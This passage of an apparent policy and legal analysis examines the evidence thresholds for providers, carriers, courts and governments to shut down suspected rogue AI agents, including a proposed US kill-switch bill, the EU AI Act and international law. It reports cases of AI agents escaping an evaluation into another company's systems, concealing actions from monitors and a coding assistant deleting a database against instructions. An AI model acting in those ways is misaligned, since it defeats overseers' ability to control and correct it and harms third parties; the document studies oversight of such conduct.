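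The regulation also applies only to companies that sell internet access to the public. A carrier that only transports traffic between other networks mostly falls outside it and has to check its contracts to see what it may do. Such carriers could act against an agent in many places at once, but they know the least about the people they would cut off.

US federal law now limits reading traffic more than blocking it. In January 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the national net neutrality rules, which had restricted blocking except for reasonable network management. Some states, including California, have similar rules. The Wiretap Act allows a provider's staff to intercept communications when this is a necessary part of providing the service or protecting the provider's rights or property. The Justice Department's manual on electronic evidence interprets this as requiring a substantial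 connection between the monitoring and the threat.

A US carrier can therefore investigate an attack on its own equipment fairly freely, but it has a weaker claim to read traffic that is only passing through to another network. In the second case, much like the AWS engineer, it may be free to block an address but unable to check the contents of the traffic first.

### What botnet takedowns show about acting early

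For years, companies have cut off botnets with court approval before knowing who ran them. In 2010 a federal court in Virginia let Microsoft cut off 277 internet domains that controlled a spam botnet called Waledac. Microsoft has used the same method many times since. It sues unnamed "John Does" under hacking and trademark law, among others, and asks for a temporary restraining order before the defendants learn of the case, since they would otherwise move to new servers.

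To get a temporary restraining order without notice under Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the company must submit a sworn statement of specific facts that "clearly show" immediate and irreparable injury before the other side can be heard. Its lawyer must also certify any efforts to give notice and explain why the court should not require it. The order expires after at most 14 days, unless the court extends it for up to the same period for good cause or the other side agrees to a longer extension. Anyone under the order can ask the court to lift it on two days' notice to the company. Under Rule 65(c), the company must normally provide security to compensate anyone wrongly restrained.

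This is a much more demanding standard than a "reasonable" belief in a risk, but it doesn't require attribution. Microsoft used the procedure in December 2024, when it sued unnamed people who had used stolen keys to get into its Azure OpenAI service and evade the safeguards. The court let Microsoft seize a website they relied on.

The 2014 takedown of No-IP is the best-known case of harm to innocent users. No-IP, a service run by Vitalwerks, gives home computers and cameras a fixed name on the internet. Microsoft found that two families of malware were using the service. Microsoft applied to a federal court in Nevada on 19 June, obtained an order on 26 June and took control of more than 20 of No-IP's domains on 30 June. It intended to block only the malicious names, but many legitimate ones stopped working too. Vitalwerks said that Microsoft's servers could not handle the traffic and that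 millions of innocent users lost service.

Microsoft acknowledged a technical error and returned the domains within days. It settled with Vitalwerks and accepted that the company had not knowingly been involved. Vitalwerks said that Microsoft had never asked it to block the malicious names, which would have been a far narrower measure than taking the domains.

Microsoft was right that criminals were using No-IP, but the measure it designed was flawed, and the court had heard only from Microsoft. The order's 14-day limit did not protect users, because they lost service immediately. A judge can test sworn evidence of harm reasonably well without hearing the other side, but someone who understands the affected network also needs to check what the order will disrupt.

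Courts would also struggle to keep up with a spreading agent. Microsoft waited a week for the No-IP order, though judges can act faster in an emergency. There must also be someone for the court to restrain. An applicant who suspects that nobody controls the agent would probably have to sue the developer or the customer who rented the machine, and a phone call to either might stop the agent sooner. A court order is more useful when a host or domain registry refuses to cooperate, or when the measure has to last for weeks.

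### Why the same firm may act too late and too early

Providers have financial reasons to wait before suspending a customer. Suspension may lose them the customer, while strangers suffer most of the harm from waiting. AWS also requires customers to cover claims that outsiders bring over the use of their accounts. But because of the limits on liability, a provider owes little for a mistaken suspension. Whether the incentive to wait or to suspend is stronger depends largely on how much the customer is worth to the provider.

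Suppose a suspension would cost a customer $2 million if the suspicion were wrong and save strangers $1 million if it were right. The threshold that counts everyone's losses is 67%. Suppose also that the provider itself would save $100,000 by stopping a real attack. (Adding this to the strangers' $1 million would lower the 67% only slightly.) The provider's own threshold then looks like this:

| Customer | Provider's expected loss from a false alarm | Provider's own threshold |
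|---|---|---|
| Small, pays $10,000 a year | $10,000 if the customer leaves | 9% |
| Large, pays $50 million a year | $5 million, at a one-in-ten chance that the customer leaves | 98% |

The provider would suspend the small customer far too readily and the large one far too late, on the same evidence and with the same harm at stake. Laws that only push providers to act faster would make them even more prone to suspending small customers too readily. Counting how many customers a provider suspends would not reveal the problem, because the two errors could cancel out in the total. A reviewer should instead compare how the provider treats small and large customers when the evidence is similar.

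Carriers have less to gain from acting than cloud providers do. They earn little from any single address, and blocking the wrong range of addresses can cut off thousands of people who never agreed to the risk. A carrier that does nothing can usually say the attack was somebody else's responsibility, so carriers will probably tend to act late unless the attack threatens their own network.

### Protection for honest mistakes

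Protecting firms from lawsuits when they act in good faith could encourage them to act earlier. Section 230(c)(2) of the US Communications Decency Act already does this in part. It protects online services that restrict access in good faith to material they consider objectionable, and those who supply the tools for doing so. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), an appeals court applied the protection for tool suppliers to a security firm whose product had blocked another company's software as malicious. In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the same court refused to protect a firm accused of blocking a competitor's programs to gain an advantage. It is unsettled whether a provider that stops a whole running machine is restricting access to "material".

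The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to monitor their own systems and take defensive measures there, as long as they don't substantially harm other people's systems. Its protection from lawsuits covers monitoring and sharing information about threats, but not defensive measures. The protection could help a victim that wants to send server names and stolen credentials to several developers, but it does little for a carrier that blocks the wrong customer. The Act was due to expire in September 2025 and a short-term extension kept it in force after that, so anyone who relies on it has to check whether it still applies.

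Good-faith immunity has a serious drawback, because firms that never pay damages for false alarms have little reason to avoid them. A good-faith test usually requires honesty but not care, so an engineer who sincerely misreads one log and takes a hospital offline may pass it. But cloud providers' contracts already remove most of the incentive for care that lawsuits could create, so new immunity would change more for carriers, and for providers facing claims from people with whom they have no contract.

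Protection would be easier to defend if it came with conditions. The firm could be required to keep the records it relied on, choose the narrowest measure likely to work, tell the customer why it acted and have someone available to hear an appeal. It could also have to pay a modest fixed amount for every false alarm, even one raised in good faith. For example, AWS could give service credits for mistaken suspensions, though its terms now rule them out. A small, predictable payment would give firms a reason to check their evidence without making them fear a ruinous lawsuit whenever they act.

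| Actor | Measure | Present standard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation running the agent | Stop the agent and cut its link to the model | NCSC advice: be able to stop it at once | Many have never tested a shutdown |
| AWS | Suspend a customer | "Reasonably determine" a security risk to anyone | Customer bears most of the loss; limited right to look inside |
| Google Cloud | Suspend a customer | 24 hours to correct a violation, or immediate suspension on listed grounds | Attacks on outsiders may require an actual breach |
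| Microsoft | Suspend an online service | Belief that immediate suspension is required | No stated test of whether the belief is reasonable |
| Model developer | Revoke access to a model | Reasonable belief in a risk or violation, or a credible risk of harm | Cannot stop open-weight models on other people's machines |
| EU internet access provider | Block addresses | Necessary for security, after detecting a concrete threat | Loss of control alone is not a ground |
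| US carrier | Block addresses or inspect traffic | Contract and state law for blocking; protection of its own service or property for inspection | Weak basis for inspecting attacks on others |
| Carrier between networks | Withdraw a route | Mostly contract | Cannot single out one machine; little evidence about who is affected |
| Company with a court order | Take over domains or servers | Rule 65(b): specific facts that "clearly show" immediate and irreparable injury | May take days; nobody checks the measure from the other side |

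## What governments must establish before ordering a shutdown

A government that wants to shut down an AI system needs a law that allows it, and that law often determines how much evidence officials must have first. A cloud provider, by contrast, can suspend a customer on a reasonable belief because the customer agreed to this in a contract. American courts have developed several standards for how much evidence the government needs before it acts, mostly in cases about people and their property. Lawmakers writing shutdown powers for AI have so far paid more attention to what officials may order than to how sure they must be.

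### Four standards of proof

The table lists the ordinary American standards from weakest to strongest. The uses in the last column are hypothetical, because courts have not yet applied these standards to a rogue AI.

| Standard | What officials must show | What it permits | Possible use against a suspected rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts, more than a hunch | A brief stop; a similar test lets a court order a provider to hand over account records | Finding out who rents a machine |
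| Probable cause | A fair probability, which may be below 50% | Arrests, and searches and seizures, usually with a warrant | Copying or seizing a server |
| More likely than not | A probability above 50% | Judgment in most civil lawsuits; permanent forfeiture of property used in some crimes | Keeping servers used in an attack |
| Clear and convincing | That the claim is highly probable | Detaining a defendant before trial as too dangerous to release | A long shutdown of a model that many people rely on |

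In an emergency, officials can often act without a judge's advance approval, but the standard of proof drops mainly when someone's safety is at stake. Police who have no time to get a warrant can sometimes search without one, though they generally still need probable cause. To enter a home because somebody inside may be seriously hurt or about to be, they need only an objectively reasonable belief that this is so.

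Officials have to apply each standard to a particular claim. The night-shift engineer put the chance of a human intruder at 60% and of a rogue AI at 9%. The 60% would likely give the police probable cause to believe that somebody is committing a crime, but the 9% would almost certainly not be enough by itself. A warrant normally has to relate to a crime, and the main federal hacking law punishes people who act intentionally, so the evidence of a hacking crime may weaken as officials become more certain that nobody is directing an agent. This will rarely matter in the first hours, when a human intruder is usually still the more likely explanation.

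The standards also change little with the stakes. In the worked example, suspending all of a customer's cloud resources was worthwhile once the probability of a rogue AI exceeded 9%. A government that needed probable cause to believe an AI had gone rogue would sometimes have to wait even when acting early would do less harm on average.

### How the FBI cleans other people's computers

The closest precedent for a government accessing thousands of private machines is an FBI operation from 2021. Early that year, hackers used flaws in Microsoft Exchange to break into email servers and install *web shells*, small programs that let an intruder send commands to a server. Microsoft disclosed the flaws on 2 March, and many owners removed the web shells, but hundreds of American servers still had them in April, when a federal court in Houston gave the FBI a warrant to delete them. The FBI kept a copy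 of each web shell as evidence and deleted the original by sending the server a command through it. According to the Justice Department, the FBI did not repair the flaws or look for other malware, and it tried to notify the owners afterwards.

Since 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has allowed one judge to authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts, so the FBI doesn't need a separate warrant in each. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the FBI used nine warrants to delete PlugX, a spying program that the Justice Department linked to hackers working for China, from about 4,200 American computers. It tested the deletion command first and found that it did not affect the computers' legitimate functions.

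Probable cause suits this measure because the measure is narrow and a judge can check the evidence for it. The FBI could describe the files it wanted to delete and did not have to prove who had put them there. But an AI agent that writes new tools for every machine may leave no common file that a warrant could describe. The operations also came late. The Houston court approved the removal more than a month after Microsoft had published the flaws, and the intruders could have moved elsewhere by then.

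### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from selling access to them. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to suspend accounts, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, could order them to use it. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, because the bill gives the department no direct access to developers' servers.

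The bill's provision on graduated corrections, such as slowing a model down or disabling one capability, does not let the secretary order them when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident. It only requires the secretary to consider such corrections when writing rules about companies' technical abilities. A company would have the controls ready, but could still decide for itself whether a credible risk justified using them.

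Before issuing an emergency order, the secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, then determine that a covered incident "has occurred". PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* summarises the sponsors' press release as describing a looser test, under which the secretary could act against a system that "can cause" catastrophic harm. The looser test might cover many systems that have never been in a covered incident.

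The bill counts four kinds of event as covered incidents:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

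Examples of loss of control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. Only the item about deaths and economic damage requires harm to have happened. Even with the words "has occurred", the secretary could therefore act against an agent that had hidden its actions from a monitor but had not yet hurt anyone.

Proof is the larger obstacle, because a victim's logs rarely show whether a goal was intended. The secretary would also need to know which company to send the order to. After Hugging Face cut off the agents in July, identifying the company took another week. The bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The secretary could subpoena records sooner, but only from a company already under suspicion.

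Unlike NIST's voluntary practices, the bill would seem to cover an agent hijacked by an outsider if neither its developer nor its operator intended the new goal. Officials would therefore not have to determine immediately whether the agent had been hijacked or had departed from its task on its own. But this coverage requires a very broad definition, which could arguably have included the Replit assistant that deleted a database against instructions, if the model behind it had been large enough and the company had earned enough from it.

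The bill doesn't specify how sure the secretary must be that an incident has occurred. A court would probably apply the ordinary test for agency decisions, under which an official must have considered the relevant evidence and given a rational explanation. An official can pass that test and still be wrong. The order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the bill doesn't mention the harm that the shutdown itself would do, so the emergency power accounts for B in the threshold formula but not C. The secretary has to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure only when writing the general rules.

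### Agents that leave a test

A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion has a good purpose, since developers often try to provoke concealment or sabotage in tests, and every test that succeeded could otherwise become a federal incident.

The exclusion is much harder to apply to an agent that leaves its test. If "outside" refers to the place, the agents were outside the test as soon as they entered Hugging Face's systems. The bill's definition of red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment" supports this reading. If "outside" refers to the activity, the agents were still in a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not stopped it. The bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI said the incident happened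 during an internal evaluation.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this doubt and also questions whether the bill would cover the model in question, which OpenAI had not released. The bill is aimed at systems that companies offer to third parties. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI was testing a pre-release model together with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the bill might cover only one of the two models.

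Lieu's published copy of the text is dated 13 July, a week before anyone knew that the agents at Hugging Face were OpenAI's. Whoever wrote the exclusion could not have had that incident in mind, which helps explain the gap. The date also weakens the complaint in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill may be a knee-jerk reaction to a single event. But the sponsors presented the breach as an example of what the bill is for, and they could remove the doubt by adding that, for the purposes of the exclusion, a test ends when the system reaches a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part.

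### When silence counts as refusal

A company that receives an emergency order has 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider, but the petition does not suspend the order. If the secretary does not reply within five days, the bill treats the petition as refused. A company that used its full 48 hours could therefore be refused a week after the order without anyone having looked at its evidence.

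The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. It doesn't seem to need the secretary's answer first, and the court could probably suspend the order while it considers the case. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, that is nearly 15 times its daily revenue from the technology.

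The bill never requires anyone to confirm the suspicion. It requires an audit, but only to verify that the company has complied. The secretary must send Congress a report that includes the determination behind the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require an outsider to check the determination. The order has no expiry date, so if the company does nothing, a mistaken shutdown continues until the secretary chooses to lift it. The company's customers, who may lose far more than the company does, have no right to petition the secretary.

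The restraining orders that Microsoft used against botnets put the burden of proof on the party that wanted to act. For a dangerous AI, there are reasons to put the burden on the developer instead, because it holds the best records and can produce them fastest. But a developer with an innocent explanation may need more than 48 hours to find it, and a developer whose agents have escaped may not know that they have. OpenAI took up to 36 hours just to match its own alert to the attack.

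One provision is that a company under a shutdown order must preserve the model's weights and its *telemetry*, the automatic records of what the system did. If the order turned out to be mistaken, later investigators would have the evidence needed to show it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and far more likely to misuse it. The July dates support his doubt about speed. They don't show that misuse is likely, although a power with no stated standard of proof and no expiry date would be easier to misuse. On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January, after which someone would have to reintroduce it.

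### Bills and orders that leave the threshold open

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the developer decide when to use it. This avoids the risk of a mistaken government order but does nothing about a developer that waits too long, as OpenAI did after its alert of 27 June. Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September, and Senator Rand Paul blocked him. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had already found that senators expected none of the AI bills then before them to advance.

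California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September that gave state agencies until 16 November to report on whether a mandatory AI kill switch was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The order creates no shutdown power, though some headlines described it as creating a kill switch. Five days after signing it, Newsom named experts to help carry it out, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

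The order's request about incident reports may be more useful than the switch. California's SB 53 requires developers to report loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so they probably wouldn't have to report an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. Newsom asked the agencies how to extend this requirement to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Reports of harmless escapes would gradually give officials a base rate, which nobody has now.

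The British government rejected an amendment on emergency shutdown powers for AI, but ministers already have a power over networks under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003. If a minister has "reasonable grounds for believing" it is necessary for public safety or national security, they can direct the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a communications provider. This might help cut off a carrier's traffic, but it isn't designed to stop a model in a data centre.

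### Europe's separate tests for investigating and withdrawing

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring stronger evidence for stronger measures. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" when the panel has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give the facts and reasons behind it.

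A suspicion at this level leads only to an investigation. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce that risk. Under the same article, it can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

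The EU AI Act gives independent experts a role before any withdrawal, which the American bill does not. But the Act was written for models with dangerous properties, and its procedures contain no deadline measured in hours. The Commission may also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting anything. That step is sensible for a model with a persistent flaw, but it is far too slow if an agent is spreading.

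The Act also has a testing gap, because it does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. It does cover testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape doesn't clearly count as such testing.

### When a president may close a network

If responders cannot find the agent, they may want to cut off a network instead. The US president has some power to do this under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606). The president can close radio stations if he "deems it necessary" for national security or defence, but must first proclaim a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or another national emergency. To close wire communication, which probably includes the cables that carry most internet traffic, the president must proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States.

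A runaway AI could plausibly count as a national emergency, but it would not be a war unless a state was behind it. The president might therefore have clearer power to close mobile phone masts than to close the cables between data centres, even though cutting the cables would do more to stop the agent. Anyone who wanted the power over cables would have a reason to blame a foreign state, which is the claim responders would find hardest to establish in the first hours. These powers come from a 1934 law, and how far it applies to the modern internet is disputed.

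The words "deems it necessary" leave the judgement to the president. The statute states no standard of evidence and does not require anyone else to confirm that judgement, though it does provide for fair compensation when the government uses or takes control of a facility. Disconnecting a national network has the largest C of any measure in the worked examples, so it is odd that the statute closest to allowing it requires so little proof.

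### The export controls of June 2026

The US government has already stopped access to leading models without a law on rogue AI. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce issued an export-control directive covering Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models. PYMNTS links the sponsors' account of the action to 12 June. The restriction ended after about 18 days.

The stated fear was that people would misuse the models, and nobody claimed that either model had escaped control. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act attributed the directive to the models' advanced cyber capabilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Evidence of capabilities is easier to check than evidence of an escape, because testers can run a model against known security flaws and repeat the test until they agree on what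 it can do. Anthropic and any official or outside expert with access to the models could do this, but customers could not because they had lost access.

Export-control law did not require the department to have an independent body check its claim first. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action, so a company has less opportunity to challenge the evidence than it would under Lieu and Moran's bill. The company can still negotiate with the department or bring a constitutional claim, but neither tests whether the department's facts were right.

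The sponsors presented the June restriction as one of the problems their bill would address. But the bill would not have supported an emergency order in that case, because a model's ability to attack computers is not a covered incident. An official who suspected a rogue AI but could not show that an incident had occurred might therefore use export controls, describe the danger as misuse and get much the same result with less evidence. A demanding threshold in a new law will have limited effect if officials can avoid it by using an older law.

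### Objective findings, or an early order

In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed limits on state governors' powers in an AI emergency. A governor would need "objective, verifiable findings" to use emergency powers, which might come from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved. Public anxiety would not be enough, nor would a laboratory's internal warning that nobody outside had examined. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence.

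One argument for such limits is that existing powers are broad. Many state laws define a disaster loosely enough to include almost any man-made threat, and then let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Legislatures and courts in several states limited these powers only after governors had used them during the COVID-19 pandemic. Fear of AI is also widespread. Cato cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity. With voters this afraid, a governor could find it easier to order a shutdown than to explain why the evidence was too weak.

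Independent findings may come too late if a governor needs them before declaring an emergency. Cato says its reforms would not stop a governor from responding in the first hours of a real crisis. That is true of the legislature's vote, which comes afterwards, but the governor would still have to wait for the findings. A body with staff on call could work much faster than the outside investigators of the July incident did, but even a day may be too long if the agent is copying itself.

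Cato's example is an AI that disrupts the power grid. Anyone can verify within minutes that the power is off, but showing that an AI caused the outage could take days, and showing that nobody controlled the AI could take longer. A rule that requires objective findings must therefore specify which of these claims officials have to establish. They can often establish harmful activity quickly, but if the rule also requires them to establish loss of control, the governor may have to wait until the damage is done.

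The proposal also seems too strict about warnings from laboratories. A developer that reports its own model as out of control risks lawsuits and lost customers, so its report deserves considerable weight even before outsiders have checked it. A company might exaggerate how powerful its models are for publicity, but admitting to a break-in exposes it to those same risks. A warning about a competitor's model deserves less weight, because the company that gives it may profit from the shutdown.

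Cato's requirement is easier to defend for the powers that Cato worries about most. A governor should need independent findings about both the harm and its cause before seizing a data centre or halting a region's networks, because a mistake would do so much damage. An order to isolate a few machines should require only that an official outside the company has seen a current record of the attack. Hugging Face could probably have shown an official such a record on 13 July.

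## Acting on uncertain evidence across borders

Suppose the night-shift engineer acts too late. The outgoing file did contain a model's weights, and a copy now seems to be running on forty rented machines in another country and attacking hospitals back home. The hospitals' logs can show the attack, but a foreign company holds the records that might show who controls the AI. The engineer's government usually cannot order it to hand them over.

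Asking through official channels is slow. In 2013 a review group set up by President Obama reported that foreign requests to the United States for such records took about ten months on average. Some allies have agreed on a faster route, and since 2022 British and American investigators of serious crimes can demand certain records directly from companies in each other's countries. The United States and China have no such agreement.

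The government may also mistake the attack for one by another state, because hostile states attack power grids and water systems too. This confusion can determine whether the government asks a rival for help or prepares to fight it, whereas within one country it mostly affects whom the police look for.

### How the suspected culprit changed the response

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025. In each two-hour run, participants played members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

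In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were under way around the world. Participants had to advise the president without knowing who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories, for reasons nobody knew.

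In every run, participants discussed who was behind the attack, because their preferred response depended on the answer:

| Suspected culprit | Preferred response | Part China would play |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
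| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Necessary partner |

Participants thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so they wanted a much faster way to attribute attacks. They also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. This is dangerous because officials would feel the most pressure to act when they are most likely to choose the wrong opponent.

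They also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These measures require evidence of harmful activity but not attribution. However, isolating a data centre is a no-regret measure only at home. The United States might seriously regret disabling one in China if China had nothing to do with the attack.

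The exercise is better evidence of what American officials would want to know than of whether they could find out, because the organisers gave participants the answer after a week. Identifying the agents at Hugging Face also took about a week, but only because their developer cooperated. The exercise simulated only Washington's side, so it could not test how Beijing would respond to an accusation or a request for help.

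### Countermeasures require a state to blame

Disabling a server in another country usually infringes that country's sovereignty, so the acting state needs a legal justification. The main justifications appear in the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote along with a commentary. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them.

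A *countermeasure* is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state takes to make another state stop breaking international law. Under Article 49, a state may take one only against a state that is responsible for a wrongful act, so an honest belief in that state's guilt is not enough. A government that disables Chinese servers because it is 80% sure China attacked it has broken the law if it was wrong. By contrast, a cloud provider that suspends a customer on a reasonable but mistaken belief usually has a contract that protects it.

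An AI that has escaped everyone's control is not carrying out any state's decision, but the state where it is running may still be at fault. Schaller (2017) explains in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* that countermeasures may be available if that state has failed in its duty to prevent harm from its territory. States disagree about how far this duty applies to cyberattacks. Where it does apply, the victim has to show that the host state knew about the attack and could have acted, which may be much easier than showing who controls the AI. A dated warning with the relevant addresses would help show what the host state knew.

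### How certain a peril must be

A state can rely on *necessity* without attributing the attack, because necessity does not require anyone to have done wrong. But under Article 25, the measure must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of another affected state. A state that has contributed substantially to the danger cannot rely on necessity.

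The International Court of Justice applied these conditions in its 1997 judgment on the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros dams. Hungary had agreed by treaty in 1977 to help build them on the Danube, but stopped work in 1989 because it feared environmental damage. The court accepted that necessity can excuse a breach of a treaty but rejected Hungary's case. It held that uncertainty about the damage, however serious, could not by itself establish a peril. Hungary also had other ways to deal with the risks and had helped cause the situation.

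The court did accept that a harm far in the future can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. The Commission's commentary, drawing on the judgment, requires a peril to be "objectively established and not merely apprehended as possible". Some uncertainty about the future is acceptable if the evidence reasonably available to the state at the time clearly establishes the peril. The acting state is not the sole judge of whether it has met this standard.

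Neither the court nor the Commission gives a probability, but a 9% chance of a rogue AI would almost certainly be too low to meet the law of necessity, even when the stakes are high enough for the cost-based threshold to allow action. Greater damage makes a peril graver, but the law still requires the peril to be clearly established.

This makes necessity more useful against an attack that has begun than against an AI that has merely escaped. If hospitals are losing their systems, a state may be able to show the peril from their logs without knowing whether a person or an AI is responsible. Stopping a copied model early, while it is quietly running on foreign machines, may do the most good, but a state would struggle to show a grave and imminent peril at that point.

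### Where the Tallinn Manual's experts disagreed

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the best-known attempt to apply these rules to cyber operations. It presents the opinions of two international groups of experts and does not bind states. Its Rule 26 covers necessity. According to Schaller, the experts concluded that a state may act only when a reasonable state in similar circumstances would. They also treated a peril as imminent when the "window of opportunity" to prevent it is about to close.

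The window test fits AI containment well. If a model's weights are leaving the network, the last chance to stop the copy may come hours before it harms anyone. But Schaller doubts that the test reflects existing law on necessity, and warns that states could easily abuse it by claiming that an early attack was their last chance to avoid a distant harm. Foreign code in a network could be there to spy or to prepare a destructive attack, and the victim often cannot tell which. Schaller knew of no case in which a state had relied on necessity to respond to a cyber incident.

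The experts left open whether necessity can ever justify the use of force. Schaller argues that it cannot. The Manual also acknowledges a dispute about whether a group with no state behind it can commit an "armed attack", which triggers the right of self-defence. It would be even harder to classify an attack by an AI with nobody behind it as an armed attack.

The experts mostly agreed that physical damage to foreign equipment infringes sovereignty, but they reached no consensus on how much loss of function is enough to do so. Deleting one program while leaving the server running might therefore need no special legal justification, but shutting down the server probably would. The British government has argued since 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty restricts cyber operations, though many other states disagree.

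### Disabling the forty machines

The engineer's government can start by blocking traffic from the forty machines within its own territory. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, which almost every state has joined, allows a member to suspend international communications if it immediately notifies the others. Blocking protects the hospitals from those machines, but the copies keep running and can attack someone else or move to other machines.

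Without the host state's consent, the government probably cannot justify disabling the machines as a countermeasure in the first hours, because the host may not know about the attack yet. It would have to plead necessity instead. It may be able to establish a grave peril from the hospitals' logs, but it also has to show that no lawful alternative was available, even a more expensive or less convenient one. If the cloud provider would have suspended the machines after a phone call, the government cannot claim that disabling them was the only way. It also needs to know what else runs on them, since disabling the host country's ambulance service could seriously harm one of that country's essential interests.

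The condition about contributing to the danger is a particular problem for the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. A private company's mistake does not automatically count as the government's. But if officials had ignored warnings that the model might escape, the host state could argue that their inaction contributed to the danger. Even a government that meets every condition must stop once the danger has passed, and the articles leave open whether it owes compensation.

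The host state's consent removes most of these difficulties. Article 20 makes an act lawful towards a state that has validly consented to it, within the limits of that consent. In the Commission's examples, permission for commercial flights does not cover military transport, and permission to station troops for a fixed period does not cover a longer stay. Consent to disconnect forty machines would not cover copying their disks. The cloud provider cannot consent on the host state's behalf, but it can suspend the machines itself, in which case the foreign government doesn't have to intervene.

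| Legal basis | What the acting state must establish | If the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure | The host state broke international law, for example by knowingly ignoring the attack | Unlawful if the host did nothing wrong |
| Necessity | A grave and imminent peril, no other way to stop it, and the other conditions of Article 25 | Lawful only if the available evidence clearly established the peril |
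| Consent during the incident | Whatever the host state asks for | Lawful if the measure stays within the consent |
| Consent in advance | The facts listed in the agreement | Lawful if those facts were present and the measure stays within the agreement |

### Why advance consent can lower the threshold

A state cannot lower the legal standard for necessity by itself, but it can consent to measures on its territory based on whatever evidence it chooses. Two allies could agree, for example, that either may disconnect up to fifty machines in the other's territory for 12 hours if a hospital's logs and a carrier's records both show an attack from those machines. The acting state would have to establish only those two facts, not that the peril was grave or that nothing else would work.

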